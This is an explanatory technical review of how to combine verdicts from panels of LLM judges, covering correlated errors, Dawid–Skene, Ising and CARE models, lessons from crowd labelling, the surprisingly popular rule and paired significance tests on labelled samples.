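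Random picking is a low baseline for how often models agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model independently chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two models would agree 54% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. Shared mistakes hurt a vote whether they come from similar models or tempting options, but the cause matters to an evaluator deciding whether to look for more varied models or better questions.

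More accurate models made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models sharing a company. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was about five points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and two points higher when both models came from the same company. Using more accurate judges may therefore not fix the problem. However, wrong reference labels would produce a similar pattern, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong together.

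Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge that graded answers against its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge gave the same wrong answer.

Newer evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper argues that the group "knows" more than the vote reveals, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. That figure is very weak evidence for the claim, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would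 be right 98.7% of the time.

These models were answering questions, not grading answers. Han and Kim's study of five current judges is more relevant, but it has only one user vote per item. When several judges disagree with that vote, the study can't show whether they made the same mistake or the user had unusual preferences.

### How shared errors mislead estimation without labels

Shared errors do more damage when the evaluator estimates accuracies from agreement, because the formula treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the earlier example, the three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors are independent, judges 2 and 3 are both wrong on 6% of items and agree on 62%. If these two share some mistakes, so that both are wrong on 15% of items, they agree on 80%. Their accuracies are the same in both cases, and judge 1 still errs independently of both.

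| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Judge 1 is the most accurate judge but now looks like the least accurate. Judge 2's log-odds weight is 3.6, more than the other two weights combined, so the weighted vote always follows judge 2 and is right 80% of the time. A plain majority is right 83% of the time, and judge 1 alone is right 90% of the time.

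To fix this, the evaluator has to know both the judges' true accuracies and that the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is partly redundant. With only the correct log-odds weights, judges 2 and 3 still outvote judge 1 by 2.23 to 2.20 when they agree, and the result is again 83%.

With three judges, the wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the model seems to fit perfectly. A fourth judge can expose the problem. If its errors are independent of the others', applying the formula to judges 1, 2 and 4 or to judges 1, 3 and 4 gives judge 1 an accuracy of 0.9, but applying it to judges 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.75. Such contradictions show that some judges depend on each other more than others do. The contradictions don't appear if all the judges follow the same misleading feature and otherwise err independently.

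### Ising models and pairs of votes

One way to allow for dependence is an Ising model, a type of model that physicists developed for magnets. It adds a term for every pair of judges. If xⱼ is 1 when judge j passes an answer and 0 when it fails it, the probability of a set of verdicts in class y is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼ(y) xⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) xⱼxₖ )

Here hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to pass answers of that class. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k pass the same answers more often than their own tendencies predict, negative if they do so less often, and zero if there is no direct link. Dividing the probability for correct answers by that for incorrect ones and taking logarithms gives the combined verdict:

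log-odds = b + Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ cⱼₖxⱼxₖ

Each aⱼ is the difference in hⱼ between the two classes, and each cⱼₖ is the difference in Wⱼₖ. If the couplings are the same in both classes, every cⱼₖ is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote. Dependence between the judges then changes only the weights and the threshold. Logistic regression on labelled verdicts has the same form, which is why it could avoid counting a duplicated judge twice.

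If the couplings differ between the classes, the best rule also has to look at pairs of votes. Suppose two judges each pass 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. They err independently on correct answers, but mostly pass the same incorrect ones:

| Verdicts | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers | Odds of being correct multiplied by | Same, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
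| Both pass | 64% | 35% | 1.83 | 4.00 |
| Only one passes | 32% | 10% | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| Neither passes | 4% | 55% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

A split vote is better evidence that an answer is correct than two passes are, because wrong answers that fool one judge usually fool the other too. If a third of the answers are correct, the best rule accepts an answer only when the judges disagree, and it is right 71% of the time. A rule that assumes the judges err independently accepts an answer only when both judges pass it. That rule is right 65% of the time, while rejecting every answer would be right 67% of the time. No weighted vote can reproduce the best rule. In the formula above, each pass adds 3.78 to the log-odds, but when both judges pass the answer, a separate term subtracts 4.34.

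*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that such losses can persist however many judges there are. In its main example, every judge passes exactly half of the answers in each class, so a single verdict carries no information. But the judges vote nearly independently in one class and as a bloc in the other, so the size of the majority reveals the class. A rule that assumes independence gets no information from the verdicts, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the model. Without labels, the verdicts would separate the two classes but couldn't show which was correct.

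In the paper's three-judge example, the probability of class 1 given votes of 0, 1 and 1 is 0.04, but a rule that assumes independence gives 0.97. The example is extreme because two of the three judges are wrong more than 80% of the time when the classes are equally common, and that set of votes occurs on about one item in 400.

Pair terms take a lot of data to estimate. For six judges, the Dawid–Skene model has 13 parameters, an Ising model with shared couplings has 28, and one with separate couplings for each class has 43. The number of possible vote patterns also limits how many parameters can be estimated, and by that limit alone, shared couplings need at least four judges and separate ones at least five.

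### How well Ising models work

The paper tested the method on six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. They judged whether about 3,000 passages answered a question, whether 4,000 online comments were toxic, and whether 1,100 news summaries were accurate. An EM algorithm fitted the statistical models without reference labels. The table shows average accuracy on items not used for fitting, over 20 random splits.

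| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, shared couplings | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are large, given that the rules use the same verdicts. Most of the improvement on relevance and toxicity came from shared couplings, which still lead to a weighted vote. The comparison does not include the best single judge.

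A poster for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* at ICML 2026 has newer results from a larger panel. The better Ising model again beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points. On the summaries, shared couplings did slightly better than separate ones, at 80.6% against 80.1%. The weighted vote's accuracy on the summaries rose 13 points with the new panel, from 61% to 74%, and the Ising model added only 7 more, so the choice of judges may matter more there than the choice of rule.

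The poster concludes that judges from the same company have consistently stronger couplings than judges from different companies. Its toxicity results support this, with average couplings of 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 between them. For relevance, the difference was small, and on the summaries, the two DeepSeek judges had a weaker coupling than the cross-company average. This fits Kohli's finding that company names poorly predict whether judges are independent.

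### Hidden factors and CARE

A panel of 20 judges has 190 pairs, too many to estimate separately from a modest dataset. A simpler explanation is often that the judges all react to the same feature of the answer. In a hidden-factor model, each answer has an unobserved value z, such as how confident it sounds, and each judge has a loading λ that measures how strongly z affects its verdict. Once the class and z are fixed, the judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that, when the loadings are small, a one-factor model behaves like an Ising model in which the coupling between two judges is the product of their loadings, so the panel needs 20 loadings instead of 190 couplings.

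Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this idea to scores. Their model has one hidden factor for quality and others for confounders, features such as length that affect the scores without being part of quality. It also allows direct links between particular judges. The version for continuous scores, CARE-SVD, works in four steps:

1. It calculates how closely each pair of judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
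2. It splits this table into a sparse part, for direct links between a few judges, and a part that a small number of hidden factors can explain.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the rest as confounders.
4. It combines the scores using weights based on the quality factor.

The third step depends on quality being what the judges have most in common. If they respond more strongly to length, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality. For cases where this seems likely, the paper suggests using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor, or preferring a factor that affects all judges about equally. The second option wouldn't help if all the judges favour long answers about equally.

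The mathematics also requires the factors' loadings to be orthogonal, which means that multiplying each judge's two loadings and adding up the products gives zero. A panel whose judges all reward both quality and length, the case evaluators worry about most, violates this assumption because every product is positive. The method tolerates small violations. An additional rule that subtracts the other factors improved the estimates in a simulation where the factors overlapped, but made the estimates slightly worse where the factors didn't overlap.

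When verdicts are classes or preferences, CARE-Tensor uses four hidden states, one for each combination of answer quality (good or bad) and confounder (present or absent). It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and estimates the states from how often the groups' verdicts occur together. This resembles the three-group method for the Dawid–Skene model, but the evaluator still has to decide which two states represent good answers.

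### How well CARE works

Zhao, Shin and colleagues used 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The paper's headline result is that its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. But voting is a weak rule for numerical scores. Compared with a simple average, CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower on UltraFeedback (0.623 against 0.686) and 5% to 33% lower across the six datasets.

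The results for classes and preferences, shown here as accuracy in percent, are less even.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
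| SHP (Reddit replies) | 62.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat voting and averaging on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of them. Dawid–Skene scored 15 points lower than a majority vote on both PKU datasets. Shared errors could have caused this by making the wrong judges look reliable, as in the three-judge example.

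The hidden factors can help an evaluator identify what the judges share. On a set of peer reviews, the first confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. For the safety comparisons, the correlation was only 0.12, too weak to show much about what the confounder represents.

CARE reduced the effect of superficial changes but didn't remove it. Adding emojis or formatting to responses moved the combined score by 0.38 points out of 10 under CARE-SVD and 0.51 under averaging. Adding a fake citation moved it by 0.23 and 0.33 points, respectively.

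They also tested non-answers that fool judges, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A majority vote passed 67% of the "Thought process:" answers, and CARE-Tensor passed none. When the answer was "Solution", a majority vote passed 56% and CARE-Tensor passed 37%. Every answer in this test was wrong, so the results don't show how many correct answers CARE-Tensor would reject.

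### Reconciling the gains with Kohli's result

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the simpler rules because the panel's effective number of independent votes is about two. However, the study didn't run CARE or an Ising model. The argument also treats the effective number as a limit on every rule, although it only describes an equally weighted average.

Suppose judge A's score is quality plus length, and judge B's is quality plus twice the length. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so together they count as one judge. Yet doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives quality exactly. This works because length affects the two judges by different amounts. If it affected both equally, no combination of their scores could remove it without removing quality too. But if each judge also has independent noise of the same size, the result has five times the noise variance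 of one judge's score.

Rules that model dependence can therefore recover part of the loss from shared errors, but only if the judges share the error to different degrees and there is enough data to estimate those differences. Kohli's correlation-adjusted weights recovered about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The studies also use different baselines. Kohli compares the rules with the best single judge and with an ideal independent panel, while the Ising and CARE experiments mainly compare them with other combination rules. On SNLI, the best judge was 6.5 points ahead of the majority vote, so a rule could beat the majority by five points and still lose to that judge. CARE's small judges also left more room for improvement than Kohli's larger ones on most tasks. No one has yet run all of these rules on the same verdicts and included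 the best judge in the comparison. So far, dependence-aware rules look like promising replacements for majority voting, but there is no evidence that they make a correlated panel as good as an independent one.

### What no rule can do without outside labels

Suppose seven of nine judges consistently prefer the longer of two answers, and the other two consistently prefer the shorter. The seven may be right because the longer answers really are better, or they may share a bias and the other two may be right. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the verdicts must return the same results in both, and each result that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

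Each method handles this with an assumption. Dawid–Skene, when started from majority votes, assumes that most of the panel is better than chance. CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor. An Ising model can show that the seven judges vote as a bloc, but they may do so because they share a bias or because they all recognise good answers. More items don't resolve this ambiguity, since they only make the estimates of the voting pattern more precise.

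A few labels on disputed items can settle the question, just as they can distinguish the correct Dawid–Skene solution from its mirror image. They wouldn't reveal errors that all nine judges share, so the evaluator also has to check some unanimous verdicts. At the 9.1% error rate on Kohli's unanimous MNLI items, a random sample of 30 would have a 94% chance of containing at least one error.

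## What carries over from research on human crowd labelling

Researchers developed many of these rules to combine labels from people, especially workers who label texts and images for small payments on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The same software can combine verdicts from language models. But findings about which rule works best may not carry over, because a panel of models differs from a crowd in how many labels each rater gives, why raters err and how often they err on the same items.

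### How the rules compare on human labels

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) reported in *Cheap and Fast* that labels from non-experts on Mechanical Turk agreed closely with expert labels on five language tasks, including recognising emotions and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Cheap labels made it practical to collect several per item, and researchers proposed many ways to combine them. Sheshadri and Lease (2013) built the *SQUARE* benchmark to compare such methods with majority voting on nine datasets with binary labels. In comparisons from this period, no method was best on every dataset.

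Zheng, Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017) after testing 17 methods on five datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on the four datasets where workers chose between classes.

| Task | Items | Labels per item | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 8,315 | 3 | 176 | 89.66 | 93.66 | 64.64–93.78 |
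| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 1,000 | 20 | 85 | 93.31 | 96.00 | 93.80–96.00 |
| How relevant is a document? (4 classes) | 20,232 | 4.9 | 766 | 54.19 | 61.30 | 45.32–61.64 |
| How adult is a website? (4 classes) | 11,040 | 8.4 | 825 | 36.04 | 36.05 | 35.34–36.50 |

In these results, more elaborate methods beat majority voting in 34 of 44 comparisons. Five methods beat it on all four tasks: Dawid–Skene, three extensions of it, and a simpler method that gives each worker a single weight. The best of them gained up to 7.5 points. A bad choice could lose far more, since one method scored 25 points below majority voting on the product task.

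The product task shows when a confusion matrix helps. Workers easily recognise that two products differ, because one difference is enough to tell, but they often fail to notice that two descriptions refer to the same product. A method with separate error rates for each class can learn this and give more weight to a verdict of "same". Accuracy understates the benefit because only about 12% of the pairs match, so rejecting every pair would be right 88% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of matches a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are real, rose from 59 for majority voting to 72 for Dawid–Skene.

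More complicated models did little better. GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item, scored at most 2.5 points higher than majority voting, and scored slightly lower on document relevance. It also took over an hour and a half on that task, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid–Skene.

On the tweets, accuracy rose by around 20 points as the number of labels per tweet went from one to ten, then barely changed. Zheng and colleagues recommend majority voting to people who want a simple method and have more than about 20 labels per item, and Dawid–Skene to those who want better results for little extra effort. With 20 labels per tweet, Dawid–Skene was still 2.7 points ahead of majority voting.

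The website ratings are weak evidence about any of the rules. Every method was right about 36% of the time, although the average worker was right 65% of the time. The handful of workers who did most of the rating may have been much worse than the rest, which the average would hide because it counts all workers equally, however few websites they rated. Alternatively, there may be an error in the data.

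Snow and colleagues collected the fifth dataset, which consists of scores from −100 to 100 for the emotion in a text. The plain mean had the smallest average error, at 12.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the median and between 12.2 and 16.4 for three methods that estimate each worker's reliability. This is only one dataset, with ten scores per text, but it suggests that badly estimated weights can produce larger errors than no weights.

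### Few judges and a full table

In these five datasets, the average worker labelled between 0.6% and 26% of the items, and most workers labelled fewer than the average. A panel of models usually grades almost every item, which gives hundreds or thousands of verdicts for estimating each judge's error rates. This favours Dawid–Skene, which needs many verdicts per judge to estimate its confusion matrices.

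Methods designed for sparse tables lose their advantage when every judge rates every item. For example, CATD, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, gives extra weight to workers who have labelled more items, but in a full table every judge would get the same extra weight. Hierarchical priors, which fill gaps in one rater's record with information from the others, also matter less.

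A panel of AI judges provides few votes on each item. An evaluator with five judges may know their error rates precisely and still be unsure about a particular answer. This affects GLAD most because it has to estimate each item's difficulty from only five votes. Guarantees that depend on a large number of raters don't help a small panel either.

### Judges that stay the same

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) describes crowds as generally large and anonymous, with workers whose motivation varies. This makes each worker's accuracy hard to measure. Giving 766 workers a test of 20 labelled items takes 15,320 extra answers, and many people don't want to take unpaid tests. Giving five AI judges the same test takes 100 verdicts, and the results stay useful until a provider updates its model.

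Log-odds voting therefore benefits a lot from the move from human crowds to model judges. Logistic regression benefits even more, because it needs a verdict from every judge on every item, and crowds almost never provide that.

Zheng and colleagues found that using each worker's answers to 20 labelled test items hardly improved Dawid–Skene, changing its accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. This isn't a good reason to skip the test with models. Dawid–Skene used the results only as starting values and then revised them using the unlabelled items, whereas log-odds voting keeps the measured accuracies. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues fixed the true classes of some items throughout the calculation, and accuracy generally rose with the number of fixed items. The gain was negligible on the tweets, where the 20 labels per item already gave good estimates.

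### Carelessness and cheap repetition

Some crowd workers answer at random to earn money faster, and a few may give wrong answers on purpose. MACE and Crowd-BT include terms for this behaviour, but language models have little reason to behave this way, so the terms are much less useful when the judges are AI. An evaluator can use a small labelled test to identify a judge that is no better than chance, then remove it.

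Careless workers are also part of why weighting works well on crowds, since giving less weight to people who guess removes a lot of noise. Weighting removes much less when the judges in a panel are about equally good, as Kohli's nine judges were on MNLI.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers designed methods to choose which worker should label which item next. These methods save less with a panel of AI judges, since having every judge grade every item is often affordable. The low price of a verdict also makes it practical to ask a judge the same question more than once. Changing the question's form, such as by swapping the order of two responses, is more useful than repeating it exactly, because verdicts on identical questions aren't independent.

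### Errors that judges share

Almost all the methods in these comparisons assume that raters err independently once the true class is fixed. Human raters don't fully meet this assumption, because some items are harder for everyone. Language models, unlike crowd workers, also learn largely from the same text, and the resulting shared errors can cause a latent-class model to overestimate their accuracy. The table shows Dawid–Skene's lead over majority voting in each study, in percentage points of accuracy.

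| Study | Raters | Datasets | Dawid–Skene's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 85 to 825 workers | 4 | 0.0 to 7.1 |
| *Beyond Majority Voting* | 4 models | 3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | panels of 5 and up to 10 models | 3 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 4 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| Zhao, Shin and colleagues (CARE) | 11 to 20 small models | 6 | −15.0 to 10.5 |

Dawid–Skene was never outperformed on the human labels. With AI judges it usually made little difference, except on CARE's panels of small models. Four human datasets are too few to establish that the method is safe for crowds, and evaluators should not assume from them that it is safe for AI judges.

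### The surprisingly popular rule

The surprisingly popular rule is a good test of whether a method transfers to AI judges, because it relies on what people know about each other. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed it in 2017 for questions where the majority is wrong and a better-informed minority is right. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer whose share of the votes exceeds its predicted share by the most.

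Suppose 100 people have to say whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sixty say Sydney and expect 80% of people to agree. The other 40 correctly say Canberra but expect 70% of people to say Sydney, because they know it is a common mistake. The average prediction for Sydney is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76%, but only 60% of people chose it. Canberra was predicted to get 24% and got 40%, so the rule picks Canberra.

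People who know the answer also understand the mistake, while those who make the mistake expect little disagreement, so their predictions show which group is better informed. Prelec, Seung and McCoy showed that, in their model, the rule always finds the right answer if the crowd is infinitely large and its members are alike. But somebody has to give that answer, so the rule can't correct an item on which the whole panel is wrong.

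### Why it fails in a simulated panel

*Beyond Majority Voting* applies the rule to language models without asking them for predictions. It takes each judge's verdict on the item and uses the table of verdicts to calculate how often another judge returns each option when the first judge returns that verdict. Averaging these frequencies gives each option an expected number of votes, and the rule picks the option whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

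With two options in random order, this calculation reduces to a weighted vote. Each judge's weight is 1 − ā, where ā is the share of items on which it agrees with another judge, averaged over the other judges. The judge that disagrees most with the rest therefore gets the most weight, even though it is the least accurate one when judges err independently and are better than chance.

The paper's inverted rule calculates how many votes each option would be expected to get if the other judges had returned different verdicts. With two options, the weight becomes ā, so judges that usually agree with the others count for more. The table shows both weights for four independent judges.

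| Accuracy | Weight, surprisingly popular | Weight, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In a simulation of 10,000 questions with these four judges, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule 79.9% and the inverted rule 90.5%. The best judge alone was right 90.3% of the time, and log-odds voting using the judges' true accuracies reached 91.4%.

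The inverted rule's gain over majority voting comes entirely from breaking ties. Its weights are so similar that three judges always outvote one, as they also do under the surprisingly popular rule. The three rules therefore differ only on 2–2 splits, which make up about 21% of items. Majority voting breaks these ties at random, while the inverted rule gets about 74% of them right. The surprisingly popular rule always chooses the opposite side from the inverted rule and gets about 26% right. Adding a fifth judge of similar skill would eliminate ties, and the inverted rule would then return the same verdicts as a majority vote. Its lead also shrinks with more options, to about one point when there are ten.

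The paper proves that, if the judges err independently and none is worse than chance, the correct option's expected lead over the average score is larger under the inverted rule than under majority voting, and larger under majority voting than under the surprisingly popular rule. A larger expected lead doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. The paper extends the proof to items of varying difficulty, but the judges must still err independently and be no worse than chance on each item, so the proof doesn't cover persuasive wrong answers that fool most of a panel.

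The paper explains the original rule's failure by arguing that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. The simulation can't show this, because its judges have no shared biases for the rule to correct. A more basic problem is that the calculated frequencies are averages over the whole dataset, so they don't include what the 40 people in the Australian example know, which is that this particular question misleads others. The original rule might still help if each judge predicted the panel's votes on each item, but the paper didn't test this.

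### Results with real models

*Beyond Majority Voting* also describes two ways to estimate log-odds weights without labels. One finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of judges agrees, like the three-judge formula behind the Dawid–Skene model. The other treats the inverted rule's verdicts as correct and measures each judge's accuracy against them.

The main panel consisted of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all far behind current models. The panel's models chose the better of two responses on UltraFeedback, answered multiple-choice exam questions on MMLU, and predicted whether a mother would listen to the next automated health message for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. The table shows accuracy in percent. Both ways of estimating the weights gave the same results with this panel.

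| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Inverted rule | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Weights estimated without labels | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The estimated weights beat majority voting on all three datasets, and with this many items the differences are not due to chance. They beat Dawid–Skene by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. On MMLU, GPT-4o alone did better than any rule.

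A simpler rule might have done as well on UltraFeedback. When the researchers replaced the Llama model with a much weaker one, the weighted vote's accuracy stayed at 73.66%. This suggests that Llama had too little weight to affect the verdicts, so the weighted vote was effectively a majority vote of the other three models. Some of the weighted vote's lead over an ordinary majority of all four would then come from avoiding ties.

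The weights estimated from agreement beat majority voting in 47 of 48 combinations of panel and dataset, and Dawid–Skene beat it in 46. The panels were made from a strong and a weak model in each of four families. The largest gain over majority voting was 14.2 points, on ARMMAN, where the weighted vote was right 84.3% of the time. Three other panels that included Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same accuracy, so the weighted vote was probably just repeating Phi-4's verdicts. With the other way of estimating the weights, the same panel was right only 68.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote, and an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which of the two estimates to trust.

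The surprisingly popular rule lost to majority voting in all 16 MMLU panels, but it won in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback. Position bias is a likely reason. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time, and the paper reports similar biases among weak models on the other datasets. Both versions of the rule subtract an option's expected votes, which discounts options that judges often choose because of their position. In one UltraFeedback panel, both versions beat majority voting by about 2.2 points. Without position bias, they would have broken every tie in opposite directions and couldn't both have gained in this way.

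### Related models and popular wrong answers

The researchers also combined all eight models in one panel. This panel had two models from each family, which made shared errors more likely. The estimated weights still beat majority voting on UltraFeedback (72.4% against 70.2%) and MMLU (up to 88.6% against 87.2%), but both results were worse than those of the panel of four strong models. If the judges had erred independently and the weights had been right, adding four weaker judges would not have lowered accuracy. GPT-4o alone also beat the eight-model panel on all three datasets.

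In another test, the researchers selected the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these, the inverted rule on 18.7% and the estimated weights on 24.8%. These figures are low partly because the researchers selected questions that the models got wrong. The estimated weights helped much more than the inverted rule, perhaps because they let one accurate model outvote two weaker ones.

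These experiments also help show when a judge needs a full confusion matrix. On the crowd's document relevance labels, a model with one accuracy per worker was right only 48.2% of the time, 13 points below Dawid–Skene. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimating one accuracy per judge worked slightly better than Dawid–Skene for most panels. The relevance labels have fixed meanings, such as "relevant" and "broken link", so raters can confuse some pairs more than others. Shuffling the options in MMLU and UltraFeedback, which have no fixed meaning, spreads each judge's errors evenly. A single accuracy is therefore reasonable for shuffled options, but pass or fail verdicts and quality grades need separate error rates.

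### What to keep from crowd research

- Separate error rates for each class, log-odds weights and the plain mean as a baseline for scores can all be used unchanged.
- Dawid–Skene and other methods that learn from agreement need some labelled items to check for shared errors. Methods that rely on many votes per item need simpler models of difficulty or none at all.
- The surprisingly popular rule fails when dataset-wide frequencies replace predictions about each item. Agreement also fails as a measure of skill when most of the panel makes the same mistakes.

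## Testing a rule on a labelled sample

Published comparisons can suggest which rules to try, but they used different judges and items. Evaluators can test the rules on their panel with a few hundred labelled items of their own.

### The procedure

1. Decide which rules to compare, how to treat ties and missing verdicts, and which measure will decide the winner.
2. Draw items at random from those the panel will really judge.
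3. Collect reference labels from people who haven't seen the judges' verdicts.
4. Divide the labelled items at random into two parts. Use the first to fit weights, calibrate probabilities and identify the best single judge.
5. On the second part, compare the rules with a majority vote and with that judge.
6. Refit the winning rule on all the labels before using it.

Many evaluators already have labels for the items their judges disagreed on, because they sent those to humans. Those items are a poor sample because they leave out every item on which the whole panel agreed.

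Labellers who know that five judges passed an answer may be more likely to pass it too, which makes the panel look more accurate than it is. Labels from another model can also make the panel look too accurate if that model shares the panel's errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

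The evaluator has to choose the best single judge using the fitting part of the sample, because the top score on any sample is partly luck. If nine judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the highest score among them on 100 items will be about 81% on average. An evaluator who picked the best judge and reported its accuracy on the same items would set a baseline that none of the nine could be expected to meet on new items.

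All answers to the same prompt should go in the same part of the sample, either fitting or test, or the test results will make the fitted rule look better than it is. Dawid–Skene, which doesn't need labels, can use the judges' verdicts on every item, but any settings chosen with labels must be chosen using only the fitting part.

With few labels, one lucky split can decide the result. Li repeated the procedure over 100 random splits, choosing the top judges again each time, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every split uses the same 350 items.

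### Comparing two rules

When two rules give the same verdict on an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item can't show which rule is better. Suppose two rules give different pass or fail verdicts on 40 of 500 items. The first is right on 26 of these and the second on 14. The first rule's accuracy is therefore higher by (26 − 14)/500, or 2.4 percentage points.

If the rules were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. By the exact version of McNemar's test, the chance of 40 tosses splitting at least as unevenly as 26–14, in either direction, is about 0.08. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 4.9 points, so we can't tell from this sample which rule is better.

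Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would be much less sensitive than a paired test. If both rules are right about 80% of the time, that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.33, because it includes the chance variation from drawing easy or hard items, even though this affects both rules alike. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for this reason.

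A small sample can reveal a large difference between two methods. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items in which one method corrects eight of the other's errors and makes one new error. The p-value is 0.04, and the 11 items on which the methods are both right or both wrong do not affect it.

With more than two classes, the rules can give different verdicts that are both wrong, and those items are also excluded from the comparison. If judges can return ties, the evaluator has to decide when a tie is correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts a tie as correct only when the reference label is also a tie.

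### How many labels a small gain needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. For pass or fail verdicts, it becomes

N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where d is the share of items on which the rules disagree and g is the gain in accuracy. The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows what a one-point gain requires.

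| Rules disagree on | Items needed | Disagreements among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of items | 1,600 | 31 |
| 4% | 3,100 | 125 |
| 8% | 6,300 | 500 |

In the example above, where the rules disagree on 8% of items, even a true gain of 2.4 points would need about 1,100 items.

The evaluator can run both rules on 6,300 unlabelled items and have people label only the 500 or so on which the rules disagree. These labels are enough to estimate the gain, but not the accuracy of either rule, which also depends on the items where the rules agree.

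The formula assumes that the items are independent. Kotawala shows how much this can matter with two neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. About 430 questions seemed enough to tell the models apart, but the figure rose to 13,600 once the calculation allowed for the questions' subjects, because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. A panel's items can cluster in the same way by topic, customer or prompt.

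Testing many rules also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the seven differences were real and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, this raises the number of items needed by about half.

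### Choosing a measure

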